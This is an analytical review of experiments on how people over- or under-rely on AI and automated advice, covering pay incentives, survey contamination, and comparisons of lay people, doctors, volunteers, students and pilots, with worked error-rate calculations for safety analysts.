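A safety analyst needs to know whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose two apartments each cost €100 a night, and a participant first estimates €80 for both. The algorithm suggests €100 for one and €140 for the other. With a weight of advice of 0.5, the participant moves halfway toward each suggestion, so the final estimates are €90 and €110, each €10 off. If a bonus raises the weight to 0.6, they become €92 and €116, and the average error grows to €12. A participant who is better at telling good advice from bad might give the good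 advice a weight of 0.8 and the bad advice 0.2. The estimates would then be €96 and €92, and the average error €6, although the average weight is still 0.5.

The analyst would need separate results for good and bad advice to tell whether an increase of 0.09 in the average weight of advice means overreliance got better or worse in the sense that matters for an HEP.

### How researchers set and report pay

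Pay varies enough between experiments to affect their results, and papers often give few details about it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers on decisions crowd workers made with AI help, covering literature up to November 2023. Of these papers, 83 report base pay and 52 report a bonus. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they chose. Eight papers don't mention incentives, and only 12 discuss how incentives might have affected the results.

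The details of a bonus can change what a participant has reason to do. In one of the reviewed studies, everyone whose accuracy exceeded 65% received a $5 bonus, so a participant who felt sure of passing that mark could not earn more by being more careful. In another, researchers announced a $2 bonus for at least the top half of participants and then gave it to everyone. A bonus is also unlikely to motivate participants if nobody explains it to them, and only five of the 97 papers discuss how the researchers explained the payment rules.

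The three experiments compared in the previous section also paid very different amounts for a correct answer. Being right instead of wrong was worth 7 cents in the income experiment (a 5-cent reward instead of a 2-cent penalty), 2 cents in the hotel-review experiment, and nothing in the used-car experiment. In the income experiment, someone who copied an AI that was right 75% of the time would expect to earn $1.30 in bonuses over 40 cases, while someone who answered perfectly would earn $2. Many participants may reasonably have decided that, at most, an extra 70 cents wasn't worth half an hour of careful thought.

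Kaur and colleagues found 36 papers in which researchers used incentives for a stated purpose, most often to make the experiment more realistic. Some researchers described the bonus as a way to simulate stakes, but the review leaves open whether bonuses and penalties do so. An analyst can't adjust an overreliance rate for low pay if the paper doesn't report how much participants earned for a right answer.

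### Very large rewards

The bonuses in these experiments were too small to show whether a reward large enough to matter in someone's life would remove the remaining errors. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) tested much larger rewards, though without AI advice. The researchers gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi reasoning tasks with no reward for accuracy, a standard laboratory reward, or one about 100 times as large, which was worth more than a month's income.

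The tasks covered four well-known sources of error. One was anchoring, which could also draw people towards an AI's answer. Another was base-rate neglect, or judging a case without considering how common the condition is. An operator makes this mistake by treating every alarm as a probable fault when faults are rare and false alarms are common. The other two were failing to reason through hypothetical situations and tending to give the first answer that comes to mind.

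Students took 40% longer to respond when offered the very large reward, so they evidently tried harder. Their performance improved slightly or not at all, with the largest gains where the quick, intuitive answer was wrong. The reward did not come close to removing the bias in any of the tasks.

Enke and colleagues offer strong evidence against assuming that people will reason correctly when the stakes are high enough. The maze results don't contradict this, because a participant who looks harder at a maze can see that a path crosses a wall, but someone who doesn't know how to account for the rarity of faults when judging an alarm may think longer and reach the same wrong answer. An operator might still do better than the students because of training in that problem. The analyst should then credit the training and not the stakes, since an operator with the same responsibility but without that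 training would do no better.

### Accountability and other professional stakes

Professionals also have to answer for their decisions, which an experimenter can imitate by telling participants that they will have to justify theirs. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites the study, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for, because accountability for speed gives them no reason to stop and check.

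In *Automation Bias*, the same research group (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) had airline pilots fly simulated flights that included opportunities for automation-related errors. This time, making participants accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect on their performance. But in an analysis done afterwards, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also linked perceived accountability with less bias in two groups of participants.

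One explanation is that pilots already feel responsible, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The comparison based on how pilots felt doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes better checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. Either way, an analyst shouldn't subtract the improvement seen in students from a professional's measured error rate, because that rate may already include it.

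Professional stakes also differ from a bonus in how they treat the two possible errors. A bonus for accuracy usually makes accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice equally costly. At work, the costs are seldom equal. Suppose an AI reports that a pump is healthy, but an operator sees signs of a fault and must decide whether to shut the pump down. Let M be what the operator personally stands to lose by missing a fault, F the loss from a needless shutdown, and p the probability that the pump is faulty. Shutting down has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

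p > F / (F + M)

If a missed fault and a needless shutdown would be equally bad for the operator, the operator would shut the pump down when the chance of a fault is above 50%. If a missed fault would be nine times as bad, perhaps because of a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, that threshold falls to 10%. If managers penalise lost production so heavily that a needless shutdown is four times as bad as a missed fault, it rises to 80%. An operator who puts the chance of a fault at 30% would shut the pump down in the second case and accept the AI's report in the other two.

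The operator's ability and effort are the same in all three cases. Fear of liability makes the operator less likely to accept a false all-clear but more likely to reject a correct one, while production pressure has the opposite effect. Many operators face both, and concern for people who might be hurt gives them another reason to avoid missing a fault, even where no law or licence is involved.

Liability can also discourage caution towards the AI. If a written procedure calls for following the recommendation, an operator who wrongly overrides it may be blamed more than one who followed it. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate use of AI advice. The managers described what they would do instead of making real decisions, so the result is only suggestive. Production pressure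 also leaves less time, which would make careful checking harder even for an operator who wanted to do it.

A performance shaping factor that applies a single multiplier for "high stakes" would hide these differences. An analyst can instead ask what happens to the operator after each kind of error and how much time the operator has for checking.

### Who is really answering

Estimates from online experiments also depend on who or what produced the answers. Many participants are practised at taking part in studies, even if the task is new to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues admitted only people with at least 50 previous submissions on Prolific and an approval rating of at least 95%. They excluded anyone who had already done their maze task, but researchers can't easily find out whether someone has done a similar task for another team. Experienced participants may know what an attention check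 looks like and how quickly they can work without failing one.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked Prolific participants to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The researchers kept 240 of 293 submissions, rejecting 18 for failed comprehension checks and 35 (12%) for breaches of integrity, including attempts to get at the solutions behind the web page. Base pay was £2.25, with a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. A bonus of that size gives people a reason both to think harder and to cheat.

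Haduong and Smith rejected a far larger share in the first version of their hotel-review study, about 75% of submissions, because participants missed attention checks, were distracted, or used AI to answer open questions. After such exclusions, the people in the final analysis can be a small and unusual part of those who took part. The two figures don't show that one panel is six times as bad as the other, because they come from different platforms and different exclusion rules.

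Crowd workers began using AI for their tasks soon after chatbots became widely available. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. People have more reason to use a chatbot when writing a summary than when clicking one of two buttons, so this estimate doesn't apply to experiments on AI advice.

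An AI agent can now complete a whole survey without the worker having to copy and paste. Westwood built such an agent and reported in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This result is not evidence of how many agents are taking part in surveys, but it means that passing an attention check no longer shows that a person was paying attention, or even that a person took the survey.

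The effect on an error rate depends on what the unwanted answers look like. If a share q of the submissions is contaminated, h is the overreliance rate of the genuine participants, and x is the rate in the contaminated submissions, then

measured overreliance = (1 − q) × h + q × x

The table below applies this formula to a contamination rate of 10%, chosen for illustration. It assumes a task with two possible answers.

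| What produces the contaminated answers | Wrong advice accepted (x) | Measured rate if the true rate is 60% | Measured rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | 50% | 59% | 5.9% |
| Accepting all advice without reading | 100% | 64% | 10.9% |
| Access to the correct answers | 0% | 54% | 0.9% |

Careless participants barely affect a high error rate such as the 56.2% from the used-car experiment. But safety analysts often work with much smaller probabilities, where a few careless participants can produce most of the errors in the data. In the second row, the measured rate is almost 11 times the true one. Recruiting more people from the same panel makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

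An AI agent could fall anywhere between the last two rows. If it solves the task well, it will reject the wrong advice and make participants look more careful than they are. If it runs on the same model as the experiment's adviser, it may make the same mistakes and accept nearly all the wrong advice. Such shared mistakes are more likely when researchers use advice from a real language model, as in the used-car experiment, than when they invent the errors themselves.

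Random clicking also pulls the ratio between two conditions toward 1, even if it is equally common in both. If one display really leads to 2% overreliance and another to 1%, 10% random clicking raises the measured rates to 6.8% and 5.9%, which shrinks the ratio from 2 to about 1.15. An analyst who applied that ratio to an operator's error rate would greatly underestimate the effect of the display. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the same amount of clicking would shrink the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.44.

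Researchers can include a few cases in which the AI is obviously wrong. People who accept its advice in these cases are probably not reading, and their number gives a rough idea of how many others aren't reading either. These cases would not reveal a capable AI agent answering for a participant, because it would reject the obvious errors too. To detect such agents, researchers need other evidence, such as records of how the answers were entered, or a smaller group of participants whom they can watch doing the same task.

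Removing inattentive people can also make a study less like the workplace. Operators get tired or distracted too, and the errors they make in that state should count toward an HEP, even though an experimenter has good reason to discard the answers of someone who stopped reading halfway through. An analyst should look for results both before and after exclusions. If the overreliance rate changes a lot between them, it depends heavily on how the researchers separated bad data from ordinary inattention.

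## Lay people and professionals compared on AI advice

To test transfer directly, researchers would give lay people and professionals the same task, advice and pay, and compare how often each group accepts wrong advice. Few have run anything close to this test. The closest comparisons come from public administration, forecasting and medicine, but the groups usually differed in more than expertise.

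### Dutch citizens and civil servants

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to act as board members of a Dutch high school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to trust.

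The researchers ran the experiment on 605 citizens in February 2020, on another 904 in March 2020, and on 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. To test for prejudice, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for some participants in the two later samples.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Citizens | Civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.1% | 4.8% |
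| Score from consultants | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The upper two rows pool both citizen samples. The lower two rows exclude the first citizen sample and anyone not of Dutch descent.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias by testing whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They found no sign of it in any of the three samples. The citizens treated the two sources alike, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human expert (p = 0.006). This test is narrower than the usual meaning of automation bias, in which an aid replaces a person's own checking. It would miss people who follow both sources equally without checking either. The task also required almost no checking, because the contradicting evidence was shown next to the score.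 An operator who doubts a recommendation usually has to go and look for such evidence.

The percentages also aren't overreliance rates, because the three teachers in the scenario were invented, so there was no right answer about which would have performed worst.

The result for names did not carry over from citizens to civil servants. Citizens followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan name, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.083, or 0.042 on the planned one-sided test). Civil servants did the opposite (p = 0.020). The ratio between the two names was 1.43 among citizens and 0.60 among civil servants, so the citizens' result would have predicted even the direction of the effect among civil servants incorrectly.

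A public scandal occurred between the two surveys. The Dutch tax authorities had selected childcare benefit claims for closer checks using an algorithm that took nationality into account, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021, a few weeks before the civil servants took part. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, 33% of the civil servants named this case.

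Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal most plausibly explains the reversal. They also consider whether civil servants' training helps them overcome prejudice, and whether the participants wanted to look unprejudiced on a survey panel linked to the government. The scandal may also explain the distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

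The study provides little evidence about expertise, because most of the civil servants, who worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies, had probably never assessed a teacher. Lay people can sit on Dutch school boards, so the citizens were about as well qualified for the task. The two groups behaved similarly when the score came from consultants (10.5% and 8.6%). The large gap appeared only when the score came from an algorithm, and the study took place shortly after an algorithm had helped bring down the government. Operators may react in the same way to a well-known failure of an AI system in their industry, in which case a rate measured before the failure would no longer apply.

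### Lay forecasters and national security professionals

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared lay people with professionals who had experience in forecasting. In one example from Boston University's summary of the research, also titled *Algorithm Appreciation*, participants estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that North America would impose sanctions in response to cyber attacks. They then received advice, which half of them believed came from an algorithm and half from a person.

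Lay people generally relied more on advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In the fourth experiment, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. NSI, which hosted a talk by Logg, describes these professionals as a national security sample.

As with the apartment prices, giving advice less weight lowers accuracy when the advice is good and protects it when the advice is bad. The professionals in the experiment lost accuracy because they discounted advice that was better than their own estimates. An analyst can't use that loss to estimate how often such professionals follow bad advice.

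Professionals may undervalue advice because they are overconfident, since someone who is too sure of a first estimate has little reason to revise it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. However, they shared biases that are widespread among the general public, and overconfidence explains the gap between professionals and lay people only if the professionals were more overconfident. The study of officials also did not involve AI advice.

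Researchers often conclude from results like these that experts generally rely too little on AI and novices too much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises the literature this way, citing work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice and novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Its own "experts" are people who consider themselves experts, whatever their qualifications. Similarly, in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, participants with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 with more. That analysis was exploratory, and moving towards advice is an error only when the advice is bad.

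### Doctors with more and less training

The rule about experts and novices fits the medical evidence poorly. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays using a short patient description and a suggested diagnosis for each. The suggestion was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each doctor. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some of the doctors believed it came from an AI system.

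Among the internal and emergency doctors, 41.73% were wrong both times the advice was wrong, and 17.32% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the radiologists, the figures were 27.54% and 28.26%. These are shares of doctors, but they also give the error rate. If rejecting the wrong advice meant reaching the right diagnosis, everyone else was wrong on one of the two X-rays, so the shares of wrong diagnoses after wrong advice were

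internal and emergency doctors: 41.73% + (100% − 41.73% − 17.32%) / 2 = 62.2%

radiologists: 27.54% + (100% − 27.54% − 28.26%) / 2 = 49.6%

The gap is about 13 percentage points. A rough 95% interval that allows for differences between doctors runs from 4 to 21 points. It would be wider if it also allowed for the small number of X-rays, some of which were much harder than others. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

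Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong on both X-rays "susceptible" and conclude that some doctors consistently follow wrong advice. Two X-rays per doctor are too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 49.6% chance of an error on each X-ray, 24.6% of them would be wrong twice by chance and 25.4% would be right twice. The actual shares are only about three percentage points higher, and the same is true of the other doctors. None of the measured characteristics predicted who was susceptible. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat the 27.54% of radiologists who were wrong twice as a fixed group of careless doctors whom a hospital could identify and retrain.

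The less-trained doctors also made more errors when the advice was right. Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 37.5 points more accurate. That puts the error rate after right advice at about 10% for radiologists and 25% for the others. Radiologists rejected much less of the right advice, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts relied too little on advice and novices too much. Training seems to have helped radiologists recognise both correct and wrong diagnoses.

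This comparison holds more constant than the Dutch one. Both groups saw the same X-rays in the same web-based tool, and no patient was at risk. The groups still differed in training and in practice at reading X-rays, so the experiment can't separate expertise from task familiarity. Many of the doctors in both groups were fairly inexperienced, and radiologists with more years of experience tended to be more accurate (p = 0.003).

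The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but followed it just as often. An analyst with only a survey of their attitudes would have wrongly predicted that they would follow AI advice less often.

In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors only correct advice, some of it with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.66% among internal and emergency doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.120). These results don't show that the mark helped the less-trained doctors more, even though only their improvement was statistically significant. The two effects differ by 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 by a rough calculation from the reported p-values, so they could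 easily be equal. The radiologists no longer rated AI advice as worse than human advice, and were more confident in their diagnosis when they thought an AI had advised them. Because the advice was always right, the experiment can't show whether a mark in the wrong place would mislead either group.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera. The endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can develop into cancer, with and without AI help. The researchers classed them as experts or non-experts by their experience with the condition.

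The paper gives its main results as percentages of all 1,034 decisions, which hides the error rates for each group. The counts behind them allow a direct comparison with the X-ray experiment:

| Doctors | Wrong after wrong advice | Wrong after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: internal and emergency medicine | 62% | about 25% |
| X-rays: radiologists | 50% | about 10% |
| Barrett's: non-experts | 63% (71 of 112) | 19% (119 of 640) |
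| Barrett's: experts | 67% (28 of 42) | 19% (46 of 240) |

The experts in the Barrett's study did no better than the non-experts, probably because the two groups were about equally skilled. Before seeing the AI's advice, the experts were right in 71% of cases and the non-experts in 68%. The non-experts averaged ten years of clinical practice and examined about 60 patients with the condition each year, compared with 15 years and 71 patients for the experts. The comparison is also very small. The text describes four experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts match six experts and 16 non-experts each judging 47 videos, seven of them with wrong advice.

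Most of the errors doctors made after seeing wrong advice were ones they had already made before seeing it. On cases where the AI was wrong, the error rate rose from 54% before the advice to 63% after it for non-experts, and from 57% to 67% for experts. When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, non-experts changed to a wrong answer in 15 of 52 cases (about 29%) and experts in 5 of 18 (about 28%). Like the veterinary radiologists described earlier, these doctors often got the same cases wrong as the AI.

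Roser and colleagues nevertheless report that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a right answer despite correct AI advice, and that non-experts were significantly more likely to correct a wrong answer with its help. Both findings have the same p-value (0.042), and both appear to come from a single test on the 97 occasions when a doctor changed an answer and the AI was right. Experts abandoned a right answer in five of their 21 changes, and non-experts did so in six of their 76. Of all the right answers they could have abandoned, experts abandoned 2.7% and non-experts 1.3%. These 11 abandoned answers, from a group of 22 doctors, are weak evidence that experts distrust AI.

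The abstract also states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the 9% is 11 of the 122 changed answers. Doctors changed 31 of their 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, or 4.4%. An analyst who copied the abstract's figure would use about twice the true rate.

All the "non-experts" in these three studies were doctors who knew what the images showed. The studies therefore compared two kinds of professional, such as radiologists and emergency doctors, and none measured how lay people would respond to the same advice. Someone who can't read an X-ray has almost no chance of finding an error in the AI's diagnosis, so overreliance among lay people might be much higher than 62%. A task that lay people can do, such as judging the price of a used car, avoids this problem but doesn't test medical skill. The 56.2% overreliance in the used-car experiment is close to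 the doctors' rates, but the tasks are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Different skill levels among volunteers

Skill at a task and professional status usually go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects reliance on AI advice. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 people who differed in skill but were all volunteers. They played Stall Catchers, an online game in which members of the public help with Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

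Each participant judged 40 videos alone and another 40 with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers sorted the participants by how well they did alone.

| Group | Participants | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

Sorting people by a single test score can exaggerate later changes, because some of the low performers were just unlucky on that test. This seems to have been a minor problem here, because the low performers also scored lower than the high performers in an earlier practice round (53% versus 83%).

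The accuracy figures put limits on overreliance. The high performers were wrong in 12% of cases with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 25%. Even if they made every one of their errors by accepting wrong advice, they accepted at most 12/25, or 48%, of it. The low performers scored about as well alone as if they had tossed a coin. If they couldn't tell right advice from wrong and accepted a share a of both, their accuracy would be

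0.75 × a + 0.25 × (1 − a) = 0.67, and so a = 0.84

They would then have accepted 84% of the wrong advice. Volunteers with the same motives, playing the same game, can therefore have very different overreliance rates for reasons unrelated to professional status. However, skilled players may well have had more practice, so the effects of skill and task familiarity are still hard to separate.

The kind of error the AI made also mattered. Inkpen and colleagues tested three versions of the AI, each 75% accurate. One caught 95% of stalled vessels but wrongly reported a stall in 45% of flowing ones. Among the eight middle performers who used it, accuracy rose from 70% to 80%. With the other two versions, the middle performers gained only about four points, which could be due to chance. The players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could reject many of its false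 alarms. An operator may similarly catch most of an AI's errors on familiar faults but few on unusual ones. A single overreliance rate for that operator would depend on how often each kind of error came up.

### Comparing across studies

Few experiments compare lay people and professionals directly, but a meta-analysis can compare experiments on lay people with other experiments on professionals. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well people performed with the AI's help. The meta-analysis compared the combination with whichever did better alone and expressed the difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the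 scores.

On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Participants included doctors, students and crowd workers, and the type of participant made no statistically significant difference. Whether people or the AI did better alone made a large difference. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

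Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same participant pool and screen layout for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

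The limits used for the blood-vessel experiment also apply here. With the birds, people were wrong in 10% of cases and the AI in 27%, so people accepted at most 37% of the wrong advice. With the reviews, people who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would have had to accept about 91% of all advice to reach 69% accuracy. Lay people from the same pool can therefore have a low or a very high overreliance rate, depending on how well they can do the task. An analyst choosing a lay study to apply to operators should first compare the two groups' unaided accuracy and the accuracy of their AIs.

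It would be a mistake to conclude from the meta-analysis that lay people and professionals make errors at the same rate. Overall performance reflects underreliance as well as overreliance. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Professionals accept 35% of its wrong advice and reject 10% of its right advice, while lay people accept 80% and reject 5%:

professionals: 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 12.5%

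lay people: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

Both groups end up with the same accuracy, although the lay people follow wrong advice more than twice as often.

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared each group's performance with AI help to the better of two baselines, the group alone and the AI alone. For example, if an AI is 75% accurate, lay people might score 60% alone and 70% with its help, while professionals might score 90% alone and 85% with its help. Both groups would fall five points short of their better baseline, but lay people using the AI would make twice as many errors as professionals using it.

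The professionals and lay people in the meta-analysis also mostly did different tasks. Researchers give X-rays to doctors and hotel reviews to crowd workers, and choose an AI system to suit each task. If professionals are less prone to overreliance but face harder cases, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

The lack of a significant difference also does not show that there is none. The results varied widely between experiments, so a moderate difference between types of participant would be hard to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues put the heterogeneity, I², at 97.7%, which means that chance in sampling participants accounts for only 2.3% of the variation. The rest reflects real differences in tasks, AI systems and methods, and the researchers could not explain most of it.

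Rare errors are a further problem because they barely affect average performance. If an AI were wrong in 1% of cases, a group that caught every error and a group that caught none would differ in accuracy by only one percentage point, provided that both accepted all the right advice. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch unusual failures, and that error rates of 1% or 0.1% can cripple a software system. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending measures that account for the consequences of different errors.

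They also suggest that researchers pay less attention to participant type and more to the relative strengths of people and AI. That is reasonable advice for building a better combination of the two, but a safety analyst needs to know how participant type affects overreliance, and that effect is still largely unmeasured.

Most of the participants in these experiments, professional or not, may have been beginners with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Participants were typically not told whether their answers were right, and only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

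Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in the experiments with feedback, although the evidence was weak (a difference of 0.34 in g, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69). The difference was larger where participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Its direction stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference.

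Professionals and lay people might therefore respond similarly to an AI when they first use it but differently after a year, because by then the professionals have seen where it fails and know enough about the work to understand why.

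## Students and airline pilots using automated aids

Airline pilots work with automated aids every day, whereas most participants in experiments on AI advice have only just started using the adviser. In the late 1990s, a research group at the University of Illinois at Chicago and NASA's Ames Research Center tested whether students and pilots would catch an automated aid's mistakes. The aids were conventional automation that monitored the instruments, flagged problems and recommended actions. They could lead users to make errors of omission by failing to report a problem, and errors of commission by recommending a wrong action.

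### Students with a monitoring aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 80 students completed eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If the student did not respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

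The flights contained 100 scored events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a false instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an event on which the aid was silent | 41% (2.44 of 6) | 3% (0.18 of 6) |
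| Followed a false instruction | 65% (3.92 of 6) | Not possible |
| Correct on the other 88 events | 94% | 82% |
| Correct on all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) repeats the published paper's figures of 41%, 3% and 65%. In one passage, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events at 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% may be the commission error rate, given here by mistake.

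The claim in the 1999 paper's abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it holds for the events that the aid missed, but the aided students did better on the 100 events as a whole. The aid raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by an average of 51.5 points when it failed. If all errors are counted as equally serious, and if students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about 20% of events.

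The 41% includes only students who did nothing. On the six silent events, pressing any button, even the wrong one, avoided a miss because it showed that the student had noticed something. This probably explains part of why unaided students missed 3% of these events but got 18% of the ordinary ones wrong. A safety analyst would usually count a wrong button as an error too, so the HEP for handling a silent failure could be higher than 41%.

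Students differed a good deal in how often they followed false instructions. Of the 39 whose results Skitka reports, nine followed all six and ten followed two or fewer. If every student had been 65% likely to follow each instruction, about three would have followed all six and about four would have followed two or fewer. Six false instructions per student were enough to show that some students were consistently more susceptible than others, whereas the radiology experiment's two X-rays per doctor were too few to show such a difference. The 65% average therefore describes few of the students well.

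Unlike readers of fake hotel reviews, these students could have caught every error by looking at another part of the screen. Unaided students noticed 97% of the silent events from the instruments, so in the rough model used earlier (overreliance = 1 − c × d), the chance d that a check exposes the error should have been close to 1. If so, the 65% overreliance rate means that students checked only about 35% of the false instructions. The model may be too simple here, since later laboratory work suggests that people sometimes look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, or notice it and discount it.

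The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, so they did not follow it because they thought it was nearly perfect. Students who believed that the aid gave wrong instructions more frequently made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

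Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. They had opportunities to make both kinds of error during the flights.

The best-known event was a false engine fire warning from the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that a real fire would also show up on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

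The pilots answered that the shutdown was the less safe choice. This counts against the explanation that they, like the operator of the faulty pump, reasonably acted on weak evidence because they feared a fire far more than a needless shutdown.

Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will sincerely believe he or she checked the warning. Analysts often use interviews and incident reports when they have no measured error rates, and such false memories would make errors of commission look like reasonable decisions based on several pieces of evidence. Correcting these accounts requires a recording of what the displays showed.

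### What the two experiments have in common

Both groups made errors of omission and commission even though they had accurate evidence available. Every student with the aid correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate, and the pilots could explain why one warning was not enough, but this knowledge did not prevent the errors in either group. An analyst could therefore have used the student experiment to predict which errors to look for among pilots, and that a briefing about other indicators would not be enough to prevent them.

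The percentages are a different matter.

| | Students | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| False instruction or warning | Six, about gauges or map points | An engine fire |
| Contradictory evidence | A gauge or map on the same screen | Five other fire indicators |
| Competing work | Constant joystick tracking | Flying a simulated airliner |
| Cost of a wrong action | A button press | The loss of an engine |
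| Share who acted on it | 65% of occasions | Virtually all pilots |

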